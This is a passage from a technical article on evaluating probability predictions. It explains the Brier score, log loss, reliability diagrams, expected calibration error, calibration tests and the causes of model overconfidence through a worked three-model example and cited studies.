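The usual reference predicts the base rate for every case, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. A skill score of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and 100% means certain and correct predictions for every case. With this reference, the skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. Model 1's 33% is the highest skill score possible for a model that can only distinguish these three groups.

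Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that the skill score is, strictly speaking, no longer proper when analysts calculate the base rate from the same cases they are scoring, although the problem fades as the sample grows. They also prove that no proper score that averages over cases can give all uninformative forecasts the same score. In the running example, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.090 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, though neither distinguishes riskier cases from safer ones. They suggest comparing a model with the best uninformative forecast available.

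Siegert thinks the base rate is often too easy a reference, and argues for using the forecast people would rely on without the model. He tried both references on 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature, using a relative of the Brier score for numerical quantities. The forecasts had a skill of about 37% against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but about 23% against a simple projection from the previous year's temperature. For a hospital that already uses a risk score, the corresponding reference would be that score.

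### Rare events and log loss

Model 3's Brier score is only 6% higher than Model 1's (0.064 against 0.060), but Model 3 predicts a risk of 0.04% for group A, about 48 times lower than the true 2%. Its predictions imply 0.3 positives among the group's 700 cases, and there are 14. A user who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the risk exceeds 1%, so acting on group A would be well worth it. If that user relied on Model 3, they would not act on group A and would miss all 14 positives.

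The Brier score barely changes in response to this because the error is small in percentage points. An error of 0.0196 becomes 0.00038 when squared, and group A contributes only 8% of Model 3's reliability penalty even though it holds 70% of the cases. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this among the score's known weaknesses. Predictions for rare events have little effect on the score, so it can favour naive systems on imbalanced data.

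Log loss is the main alternative. It is the average over all cases of −ln p for positives and −ln(1 − p) for negatives, and it too is strictly proper. Each positive in group A has a log loss of 3.91 under Model 1 and 7.78 under Model 3, while its squared error is almost the same under both, at 0.960 and 0.999. Across all 1,000 cases, log loss rises 32%, from 0.213 to 0.282, and group A accounts for about 59% of the rise. Model 3 still does better than a constant prediction of 10%, which has a log loss of 0.325, but Model 2 does worse, at 0.416.

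The Brier score and log loss can disagree about which of two models is better. Hoessly, a statistician at University Hospital Basel, repeats an older example in which an event has a true probability of 10%. A model that predicts 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and one that predicts 25% has 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out scores better. That model's expected log loss is infinite, because the event will sometimes happen and −ln p has no upper limit as p approaches 0. Most people who had to prepare for the event would prefer the 25% prediction.

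Log loss's sensitivity to confident errors can also be a nuisance. Kolassa works through 64 invented predictions in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Two of the eight cases predicted at 0% turn out positive, and one of the eight predicted at 100% turns out negative. The Brier score is 0.199, better than the 0.249 from always predicting the base rate, but the log loss is infinite. A few mislabeled cases can dominate the log loss. Under Model 3, a single positive in group A adds 7.78 to the total, while the group's 686 negatives together add 0.29. Log loss is the safer score when wrongly dismissing a case could be disastrous and the labels are sound. The choice is harder when the labels are doubtful, and reporting both scores takes little extra work.

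### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The different treatment of small probabilities has an explanation in terms of decisions. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that the best threshold is c. A user with that threshold misses a positive case with prediction p whenever c is above p. Averaged evenly over all values of c between 0 and 1, the cost of those misses is the area under 1 − c from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2. A negative case raises a false alarm whenever c is at or below p, at an average cost of p²/2. These are half the squared errors. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of two, which affects no ranking.)

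In the running example, Models 1 and 3 lead to different decisions about group A only for users with thresholds between 0.04% and 2%, which is about 2% of the range of possible thresholds. Log loss is the same kind of average, with each threshold c weighted by 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is 101 at a threshold of 1% and 4 at a threshold of 50%.

This reading also underlies a strong criticism of the Brier score. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagine a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence and removing the nodes does little harm, so a low risk threshold for removing them is appropriate. They took a calibrated model and shifted its log-odds up by 1 to overestimate risk and down by 1 to underestimate it. The calibrated model had the best Brier score,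 0.139. The underestimating model had a better Brier score than the overestimating one, 0.154 against 0.171, but its net benefit at a 5% threshold was lower, 0.148 against 0.158.

The same reversal occurred with two yes-or-no tests. The first detected 50% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients, while the second detected 95% and cleared 50%. The first had the better Brier score however it was calculated. At a 5% threshold, though, the second had the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098, and even operating on everybody had a higher net benefit than using the first test.

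Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but argue that the problem comes from averaging over thresholds no clinician would use, and that an analyst can average over only the plausible ones. Their bounded version of the score raises predictions below the range of plausible thresholds to its lower end and lowers predictions above the range to its upper end. It then takes squared errors, subtracts the same quantity for a perfect forecaster, and divides by the width of the range. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, Model 3's average loss is 12% higher than Model 1's, compared with 6% higher on the ordinary Brier score.

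The bounded Brier score, which averages loss only over a plausible range of decision thresholds, was tested on models of breast cancer risk, where experts recommend preventive tamoxifen at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, tuned to perform well around 2%, had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263), but within the plausible range it had the lowest average loss of the four, about 18% below the others. In a rerun of the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the bounded score ranked models much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

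*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead weights thresholds by their clinical relevance. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners cannot easily supply or justify a setting for the weighting curve's spread. A range of thresholds also has to be chosen, but clinicians who use net benefit already have to specify one.

The ordinary Brier score remains reasonable when a model will serve many users whose costs are unknown. When the threshold is known, net benefit is more directly relevant to the user's question. Fewer than 15% of the conference papers that Flores and colleagues reviewed used a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss.

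### Five misconceptions

In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) tests five common misreadings of the score by simulation. He assigned true risks to 300 or 1,000 simulated patients, drew their outcomes at random and scored various predictions, 5,000 times for each setting. Some of the risks came from regressions on an American health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. He treated the fitted probabilities as the true risks, so he knew what a perfect model would predict.

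A model that predicts every true risk exactly will usually score above 0, although people often assume that a perfect model scores 0. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions equal to the true risks had a median score of 0.054 for osteoporosis, 0.168 for smoking and 0.167 when risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The best prediction for a 30% risk is 30%, which has an expected score of 0.21. A score of exactly 0 requires every prediction to be 0 or 1 and correct, and Hoessly would respond to such a score by looking for an error in the data or the code.

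A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, although some reference works say it does. Older scikit-learn documentation told users that the lower the score, the better calibrated the predictions, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says much the same. Hoessly added ten percentage points to every osteoporosis prediction, so that the model predicted an average risk of about 17% in a population where 7% had the disease. The median score rose only from 0.054 to 0.064, still far below the 0.168 of the perfect smoking model, so anyone who read the score as a measure of calibration would choose the wrong model. Predicting the base rate for everyone gives a score of about 0.065, so a skill score would have shown that the bias removed almost all of the model's advantage over that baseline.

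The score also doesn't distinguish one kind of miscalibration from another. When risks were spread evenly, raising every prediction by ten points gave a median score of 0.176, and so did moving each prediction up or down by ten points at random. The average prediction was 9.5 points too high in the first case and right in the second. The version of the paper published in 2026 adds an example with two pairs of patients. One pair has risks of 30% and 70% and receives exactly those predictions. The other has risks of 20% and 80% and receives predictions of 44% and 100%. Both pairs have an expected score of 0.21 (the paper gives 0.2 for the second), but the second pair's predictions are 22 points too high on average.

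A lower Brier score also doesn't always mean a better model. When two models are scored on the same cases, the one with the lower score is usually better, but the difference can be due to chance. With 300 patients, 95% of the perfect osteoporosis model's scores fell between 0.037 and 0.074, a range much wider than the gap between a good model and a slightly worse one. Comparing scores across populations can be meaningless. A perfect prediction has an expected score of 0.09 for a 10% risk and 0.16 for a 20% risk. That difference of 0.07 is seven times what an error of ten percentage points adds to the expected score.

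Brier scores from different populations are not comparable even when the base rates are similar, though some researchers advise comparing them in that case. Hoessly describes three populations in which half the people are positive. Predictions equal to each person's true risk score 0.25 if everyone's risk is 50%, about 0.17 if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0 if half the people are certain to be positive and half certain to be negative. In Murphy's terms, uncertainty is 0.25 in all three populations, while resolution is 0, 0.083 and 0.25. Skill scores, which divide by the base-rate score, also differ, at 0%, 33% and 100%. Hoessly recommends comparing models on the same people, against a base-rate prediction, with a confidence interval for the score and a separate check of calibration.

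The last two misconceptions are that a model scoring close to the base rate is useless and that no sensible model can score worse. When true risks lie close together, even perfect predictions can improve only slightly on the base rate. In samples of 300, the perfect osteoporosis model beat it by a median of only 0.010. When true risks were spread between 0 and 20%, perfect predictions did worse than the base rate in 6% of samples, partly because the base rate was calculated from the sample's own outcomes, which aren't available when the predictions are made. Hoessly expects both problems to be less common in larger studies.

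### Scoring the positives alone

Some researchers distrust the overall Brier score when positives are rare. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, a 2021 study of medical images, gives the example of a program that predicts 0 for every image in a test set with one positive in 100. The program scores 0.01, which looks excellent. The study therefore recommends calculating the Brier score separately for positives and negatives, as Wallace and Dahabreh suggested. They concluded in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data* (2012) that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of the rarer class.

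The program's Brier score of 0.01 is unimpressive, because predicting 1% for every image would score 0.0099. Scoring the positives and negatives separately has a more serious defect. Every outcome among the positives is 1, so a program that predicts 100% for every image gets a perfect 0 on them. The score for the positives alone is not proper, because a model can improve it by raising all its predictions.

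In the running example, Model 1's predictions are exactly right and Model 2's odds are nine times too high. Yet on the 100 positives alone, Model 1 has a Brier score of 0.427 and Model 2 has a much better (lower) score of 0.150. Model 1 also appears to underestimate the positives badly, because it gives them an average risk of 40%. However, 14 of them came from a group in which 98% of cases are negative, so 2% was the correct prediction for each of those.

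Adding the separate score for the negatives does not remove the bias. Model 2 scores 0.120 on the negatives and Model 1 scores 0.020, so the sums are 0.271 and 0.447, and Model 2 still has the lower, better total. The sum weights the two classes equally, so it is twice the Brier score the model would have in a population that was half positive. Model 2's predictions would be exactly right in that population. For example, Group A would have nine times as many positives per negative as it does now, and its true risk would be 15.5%.

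Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that the mean squared error within each class stays the same when the base rate changes, provided the distribution of predictions within each class does not change. Analysts can therefore use the two class-specific errors, much like sensitivity and specificity, to compare a model's performance on each class across datasets. For the same reason, these errors alone are not enough to judge whether the probabilities suit a given population.

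*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) used 36 datasets to compare methods that rebalance the training data with a method that leaves the class mix alone. The rebalancing methods had significantly better Brier scores on the rarer class, but plots of predicted against observed frequencies showed that they were less well calibrated. They mostly overestimated the probability of the rarer class, which improved their scores on it. The method that left the class mix alone was well calibrated on 21 of the 36 datasets.

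## Reliability diagrams and single-number calibration errors

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution in one number, so it does not show which predictions are wrong or in which direction. A reliability diagram, which medical papers usually call a calibration plot or calibration curve, shows both.

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst sorts the test cases by predicted probability and divides them into bins. Each bin becomes a point whose horizontal position is the bin's average prediction and whose height is the share of its cases that are positive. The analyst then adds a diagonal line from 0% to 100%. A calibrated model's points lie on this line, apart from sampling error.

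In the running example, groups A, B and C can serve as the bins. All three models have points at heights of 2%, 13% and 60%, because the outcomes are the same. Only the points' horizontal positions differ. Model 1's points lie on the diagonal. The table gives the horizontal positions for the other two models and the vertical gap between each point and the diagonal, in percentage points.

| Group | Observed share | Model 2 prediction | Gap | Model 3 prediction | Gap |
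|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15.5% | −13.5 | 0.04% | +2.0 |
| B | 13% | 57.4% | −44.4 | 2.2% | +10.8 |
| C | 60% | 93.1% | −33.1 | 69.2% | −9.2 |

### Reading the curve

A point below the diagonal means that fewer of those cases turned out positive than the model predicted, so the predicted risk was too high. A point above the diagonal means that the predicted risk was too low. All of Model 2's points lie below the diagonal, so it overestimates risk throughout.

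Model 3's points lie above the diagonal for groups A and B and below it for group C, which is the pattern of an overconfident model. If a model's predicted log-odds are always double the true log-odds, 25% of the cases it puts at 10% are positive, as are 75% of those it puts at 90%. The full curve is an inverted S, steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. An underconfident model produces an ordinary S. If its predicted log-odds are always half the true log-odds, about 16% of the cases it puts at 30% are positive, as are about 84% of those it puts at 70%.

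Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that the gaps should also be read horizontally, because an analyst can change the predictions but not the outcomes. On that reading, Model 2's point for group B is 44 percentage points too far to the right.

The diagram also needs a histogram of the predictions, usually drawn underneath. Without one, the point for group A, with 700 cases, looks as important as the point for group C, with 100. A program that predicts 10% for everyone has a single point exactly on the diagonal, and only the histogram shows that every case got the same prediction. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues recommends plotting the predictions for positives and negatives separately. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, this showed very low predictions for most benign tumours and a wide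 spread of moderate to high predictions for malignant ones.

### How the bins change the picture

On real data, the analyst has to choose the bins, unlike in the running example. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of probability, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of cases, often a tenth of the sample.

When positives are rare, most predictions are low, so equal-width bins leave few cases at the top of the scale, where many decisions to act are made. If three of the five cases in a bin are positive, the observed share is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Silva Filho and colleagues redraw a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. Only one forecast was 80–89% and one was above 90%, and it rained both times. The two points at 100% therefore give almost no evidence about calibration.

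Merging bins reduces the noise but can hide errors. With just two bins, and each forecast placed at the midpoint of its original range, the forecasts below 50% average 28% and rain followed 29% of them, so they look almost perfectly calibrated. Yet rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. That gap may be chance with so few forecasts, but a two-bin diagram would not show it.

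Equal-count bins avoid nearly empty bins, but the top bin can cover a very wide range of predictions. Suppose an analyst splits the 1,000 cases of the running example into five bins of 200, dividing a group at random where a boundary falls inside it. The top bin then contains all of group C and half of group B. Model 3's average prediction in that bin is 35.7%, and 36.5% of the cases are positive, so the point lies almost on the diagonal, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The model predicted 2% for half of these cases, whose true risk was 13%, and 69% for the other half, whose true risk was 60%.

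Small changes in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram too. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp upward spike at predictions of about 25%. An analyst could try several versions and pick the most flattering one without readers knowing.

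### Sampling error and sample size

The running example has so far assumed that each group's observed share equals its true risk, but in a real test set the share would vary by chance. The standard error of an observed share r among n cases is √(r(1 − r)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. That gives 60% plus or minus 10 percentage points for group C, 13% plus or minus 5 for group B, and 2% plus or minus 1 for group A. Group C's interval just includes Model 3's prediction of 69.2%, so 100 cases are not quite enough to detect an error of nine points.

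Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much a calibration curve can vary by chance. They took a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed its predictions were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. About 43 patients in each study deteriorated. For predictions below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%. At a prediction of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A researcher who had only one of these studies could have reported serious miscalibration even though the model was perfectly calibrated.

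A common rule of thumb is that drawing a calibration curve takes at least 200 positives and 200 negatives, twice the minimum of 100 each for estimating the calibration slope. The running example has enough cases for the slope but not for the curve. At its base rate of 10%, 200 positives require 2,000 cases, and at a base rate of 0.5% they require 40,000.

*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which even 200 positives and 200 negatives were often too few. Precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread, which a count of positives does not reflect. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting from the expected base rate, AUROC and spread of predictions, and the desired width of the confidence intervals.

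For the covid-19 model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports that a 95% interval 0.1 wide for the AUROC needs 347 patients, while one 0.3 wide for the calibration slope needs 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. A study large enough to assess ranking can therefore be much too small to assess calibration. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) also allows for uncertainty about the model's expected performance. It calculates a sample size of 1,181 patients, compared with 1,056 when it applies Riley's method, and the calibration slope determines both figures.

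These calculations concern the slope, not the curve. In the running example, 1,000 cases would give Model 1's slope a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.15, close to the width Riley and colleagues aimed for, but would still leave a range of almost 20 percentage points for the true risk in group C.

### Diagrams without bins

A smoothed curve replaces the bins with a moving average. At each predicted probability, it estimates the share of positives among cases with similar predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the analyst sets the percentage of cases that count as neighbours. The curve covers only the range of predictions the model made, because outside it a lack of data can move the estimate away from the diagonal. Smoothing avoids abrupt jumps at bin boundaries, but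 the analyst still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and a large one can hide real calibration errors.

Dimitriadis and colleagues wanted a method that required no choices from the user. Their CORP diagram (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm) assumes only that the true frequency of positives never falls as the prediction rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each case in its own bin, so every observed frequency is 0 or 1. Wherever a bin has a higher frequency than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their pooled frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never decrease from one bin to the next.

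Suppose six cases, sorted by prediction, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The frequency falls from 1 in the second case to 0 in the third, so the algorithm pools them at 1/2. The fourth case has a frequency of 0, which is lower than 1/2, so it joins the pool and the frequency becomes 1/3. The algorithm then stops because the sequence, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, never decreases. In the running example, cases with equal predictions start in the same bin and the frequencies already rise from 2% to 13% to 60%, so the CORP diagram has the same three points as before.

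On a CORP diagram, each merged bin appears as a flat stretch. For one of the Niamey forecasting systems, one stretch at 12.5% covered forecasts of about 17% to 38%, and another at 48% covered forecasts of about 40% to 81%. The forecasts in the lower range were all too high, and those near the top of the upper range were much too high. No other set of bins with non-decreasing frequencies would give the corrected predictions a better Brier score or log loss on the same data.

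The drawback is that the algorithm assumes the true risk never falls as the prediction rises. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that where the risk does fall, the algorithm pools the affected cases and draws a flat stretch. An analyst would see a sign of miscalibration but not the dip. Dimitriadis and colleagues regard such dips as counterintuitive and usually as artefacts. That is reasonable for most models, though a model applied to an unfamiliar population could be an exception.

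CORP does not remove sampling error either, but two kinds of band can show it. Consistency bands, drawn around the diagonal, show where the curve would usually fall if the model were calibrated. Confidence bands, drawn around the estimated curve, show the plausible values of the true frequency. In group C, if Model 3's prediction of 69.2% were right, a sample of 100 would usually contain between 60 and 78 positives. The observed 60 is at the edge of the consistency band, just as 69.2% is at the edge of the confidence interval. The bands narrow more slowly when predictions are continuous, because halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many when a model issues only a few distinct predictions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper on the same method, also shows confidence bands that do not depend on large-sample approximations.

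### Expected calibration error

Researchers who compare many models often want a single number instead of a diagram. The most common one in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ wₖ |rₖ − pₖ|.

Here wₖ is the share of cases in bin k, rₖ their observed share of positives and pₖ their average prediction. It uses the same gaps as the reliability term of the Brier score but does not square them. With groups A, B and C as the bins,

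Model 2: 0.7 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.216

Model 3: 0.7 × 0.020 + 0.2 × 0.108 + 0.1 × 0.092 = 0.045.

Model 2's predictions are therefore wrong by an average of 21.6 percentage points. ECE does not show the direction of the error, so a model that underestimated every risk by the same amounts would have the same ECE. Some papers use the name ECE for a different quantity. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases classified correctly, rather than the share of positives. By that formula, Model 1, whose probabilities are exactly right, would have an ECE of 0.82 at a 50% threshold, mainly because it predicts 2% for group A and classifies 98% of the group correctly. Their finding that ECE is a poor measure for binary classifiers may be largely due to this definition.

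ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With the five equal-count bins described earlier, Model 3's ECE falls from 0.045 to 0.026, although its predictions and the outcomes are unchanged. Merging bins never raises the ECE, and lowers it whenever the merged bins have errors in opposite directions.

Splitting bins raises ECE because it adds noise. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance deviations above and below the diagonal add up instead of canceling. On new samples of 1,000 cases with the same mix of groups, Model 1 has an expected ECE of about 0.011 with three bins, even though it is perfectly calibrated. With 100 bins of ten cases, its expected ECE is about 0.052, which is more than Model 3's real errors produce in the calculation above. ECE is therefore biased upward, and the bias is worst for well-calibrated models, small samples and large numbers of bins.

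The ADNEX results clearly show this bias. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model on the 894 test patients, its ECE was 0.017, but the 95% interval ran from 0.019 to 0.050, entirely above the estimate. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, recalculating the ECE on many random samples drawn with replacement from the same patients. Each redraw adds noise, which raises the ECE.

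### Why a constant prediction can win

The program that predicts 10% for everyone and Model 1 both have an ECE of 0, the best possible value. ECE is therefore not strictly proper, although the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues says it is. In finite samples, a developer who chose between them by ECE would tend to choose the constant prediction, which cannot distinguish between patients, over the true probabilities from Model 1. On random test sets of 1,000 cases, the constant prediction has an expected ECE of about 0.006, compared with 0.011 for Model 1, because one large bin has less noise than three smaller ones.

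*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers, one of which always predicted the base rate, on a range of datasets. This constant predictor had the best average rank, 3.16, on the global estimated calibration index (ECI), a relative of ECE. The index divides each bin's gap by the largest gap possible at that prediction and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect score is 1. (Van Calster and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an average of squared gaps.) A neural network pretrained on tabular data ranked first on both log loss and the Brier score.

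Newer measures remove some of these defects. The integrated calibration index averages the gaps between a smoothed curve and the diagonal over all cases, so it needs no bins, though it depends on the smoothing. The CORP method measures miscalibration as the amount by which the algorithm's corrected predictions improve the Brier score. For Model 2 this equals the reliability term, 0.063. The CORP measure requires no choices by the analyst, but because the algorithm fits its corrections to the same outcomes, the measure can never be negative and is usually above zero even for a perfect model. Manokhin and Grønhaug report that the index in the 2026 benchmark has a lower average bias than ECE. All of these measures still give a perfect score to a constant prediction that matches the base rate. Reporting them with a measure of discrimination or a proper score addresses this problem.

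### Statistical tests of calibration

A calibration test checks whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long popular in medicine, divides cases into groups, usually ten, by predicted risk. For each group, it squares the difference between the observed and expected number of positives and divides by the variance that the predictions imply. It then adds up the results, and a large total is evidence against calibration. For the three groups in the running example, the usual 5% cut-off is 7.8 if the model was built on other data.

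The total is a poor guide to how serious the errors are. It is 429 for Model 2 and 759 for Model 3, although Model 2's average error is nearly five times as large. Group A contributes 645 of Model 3's total because the model predicted 0.3 positives there and 14 occurred. The high total is a useful warning of this error, which barely affects the Brier score, but it does not show which group the error came from.

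The result also depends heavily on sample size. If a model's odds are 10% too high, it predicts 14.1% for group B instead of 13%. In 1,000 cases, that error adds only about 0.5 to the total, so the model would normally pass. In 100,000 cases it adds 55, and the model would fail by a wide margin even though the error would change few decisions. A pass in a small study is therefore weak evidence of calibration, and a failure in a very large one may not matter.

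Researchers still use the test, although Van Calster and colleagues advise against it. The systematic review *Risk prediction model for cervical lymph node metastasis of papillary thyroid microcarcinoma* lists several models published between 2021 and 2024 whose developers relied on it.

Spiegelhalter's test needs no groups. If a model's probabilities are right, its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over all its predictions. The test subtracts this from the actual Brier score and divides by the standard error, which gives

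Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Z values beyond about ±2 are evidence of miscalibration. Model 3 has a Z of 14 because its actual Brier score is much worse than its confident predictions imply. Model 2 has a Z of −3.4 because its actual score of 0.123 is better than the 0.147 its predictions imply, even though the model is badly calibrated.

The test can miss calibration errors because of the factor (1 − 2p), although Manokhin and Grønhaug describe it as a measure of calibration alone. Errors at predictions of 50% get no weight, and errors in the same direction on opposite sides of 50% can cancel. Suppose a model predicts 30% for 100 cases with a true risk of 40%, and 70% for 100 cases with a true risk of 80%. It underestimates every risk by ten percentage points, but its expected Z is 0.

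| Predictions | ECE | Global calibration index (1 is best) | Hosmer–Lemeshow total | Spiegelhalter's Z | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Model 2 | 0.216 | 0.70 | 429 | −3.4 | 0.123 |
| Model 3 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 759 | 14.0 | 0.064 |
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

Only the Brier score separates Model 1 from the constant prediction.

### What reporting guidance asks for

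*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models, whether by regression or machine learning. Under the checklist, authors should name every measure and plot they used and explain why, justify the sample size, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. If they rebalanced their training data or recalibrated the model, they should also describe how. The checklist does not require a calibration plot by name, but its glossary describes a smoothed curve of observed against predicted values as the best way to assess calibration.

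TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy it and still describe a badly calibrated model or a study that was too small. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate tool for assessing a study's quality and risk of bias.

The guidance by Van Calster and colleagues is more specific about measures. Its published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 and reviews 32 of them. It lists four items as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome class. The 2024 version rates ECE and related measures as acceptable but not essential, because they do not show the kind or direction of the error. It recommends a smoothed calibration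 plot over a grouped one, and strongly recommends showing the plot's uncertainty when a model is tested on a new population. When a model is tested on the population it came from, the 2024 version accepts the calibration slope alone, since the average prediction there is usually about right.

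## What overconfidence means and where it comes from

People often call a model overconfident when its calibration plot deviates from the diagonal. They use the word for at least three errors, which have different causes and need different corrections.

### Three errors that share a name

In the strict sense, an overconfident model's predictions are too extreme in both directions, so its calibration slope is below 1, as Model 3's is.

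Some people also call a model overconfident when its risks are too high, as Model 2's are. Overestimation is a better name for this, because Model 2's log-odds have the right spread and only need shifting down.

Overconfidence can also mean too much certainty that a case belongs to the more common class. Suppose a model divides Model 1's odds by 9, the reverse of Model 2's error. It predicts 0.2% for group A, 1.6% for group B and 14% for group C, where 60% of cases are positive. At a 50% cut-off, it labels all 1,000 cases negative and gives that label an average probability of 98%, although only 90% of the cases are negative. Its calibration slope is 1, and every risk it predicts is too low.

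Machine-learning researchers usually define confidence as the probability a model gives to the class it rates as more likely. They call the model overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. This definition mixes the three errors together.

| Predictions | Average risk | Calibration slope | Average confidence | Accuracy at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10.0% | 1 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
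| Model 2 | 31.6% | 1 | 79.9% | 77.2% |
| Model 3 | 7.4% | 0.5 | 96.5% | 92.0% |
| Model 1's odds divided by 9 | 1.9% | 1 | 98.1% | 90.0% |

Model 2 looks almost well calibrated by this measure, although its predicted risks are wrong by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Its confidence is too low for group A (84%, when 98% of its labels there are correct) and much too high for groups B and C, so the errors nearly cancel in the average.

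Strict overconfidence can also occur alone. If half the cases have a 20% risk and half an 80% risk, doubling the log-odds gives predictions of 5.9% and 94.1%. The average prediction is still 50%, so the model neither overestimates risk nor favours one class. Changes in the class mix are a common cause of the two errors that leave the slope at 1, while the mechanisms below mostly affect the slope.

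### Overfitting and too few positives

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample along with real ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training cases, 100 of them positive, and estimates a separate risk for each of 50 postcodes with 20 cases each. Suppose also that the true risk is 10% in every postcode. By chance, about six postcodes will have no positives and about seven will have four or more. The model will predict 0% for the first group and at least 20% for the second, but about 10% of new cases in both groups will be positive.

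Medical statisticians describe this danger using events per parameter, the number of positives divided by the number of quantities the model estimates. Here it is 100 / 50, or 2. With five regions of 200 cases instead, it would be 20, and most predictions would fall between 6% and 14%. When positives are rare, the number of positives matters more than the number of cases, because 20 cases with a 10% risk contain only two positives on average.

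Real models learn both signal and noise. Only the signal carries over to new cases, so the predicted log-odds are too widely spread and the calibration slope usually falls between 0 and 1. This overconfidence does not show up in the training data, because an ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of 1 on the cases it was fitted to.

### Log loss on separable data

Some training sets are separable, which means that the model can put every positive on one side of a boundary and every negative on the other. Once it does, scaling up its weights always makes its predictions more certain and lowers the log loss, even though the boundary stays in place and the model has no new evidence. Suppose every training case is on the correct side with log-odds of 1 or −1, so that positives get 73% and negatives 27%. The average log loss is 0.313. Doubling the weights raises the 73% to 88% and lowers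 the loss to 0.127. Multiplying the original weights by five gives 99.3% and a loss of 0.007.

There is therefore no best set of weights, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that gradient descent, the usual training method, makes the weights grow without bound on such data. Predictions end up close to 0 or 1, which is right only if the true risks are too. Separation is typical when a model has more parameters than cases, and it can happen by chance in a small dataset. Developers limit the problem by penalising large weights (regularisation) or stopping training early.

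### Many parameters and a correct model

A classifier can be overconfident even when its model is correct and the data are not separable. Bai and colleagues studied unpenalized logistic regression on data generated by a logistic model of the same form. They let the number of cases n and the number of parameters d grow together at a fixed ratio, with n much larger than d. Among cases with a given prediction above 50%, the true share of positives was always lower than predicted, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. Below 50%, the true share was higher than predicted, by a symmetric amount.

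Each estimated weight contains a small error. Across 100 weights, these errors add up and make the weights too large overall, which produces more extreme log-odds. The errors also tilt the weights away from their true direction, so part of each case's score is noise. Li and Sur (2025) base a correction on this tilt in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*. The further the fitted weights point from the true ones, the more their method pulls each prediction towards the average.

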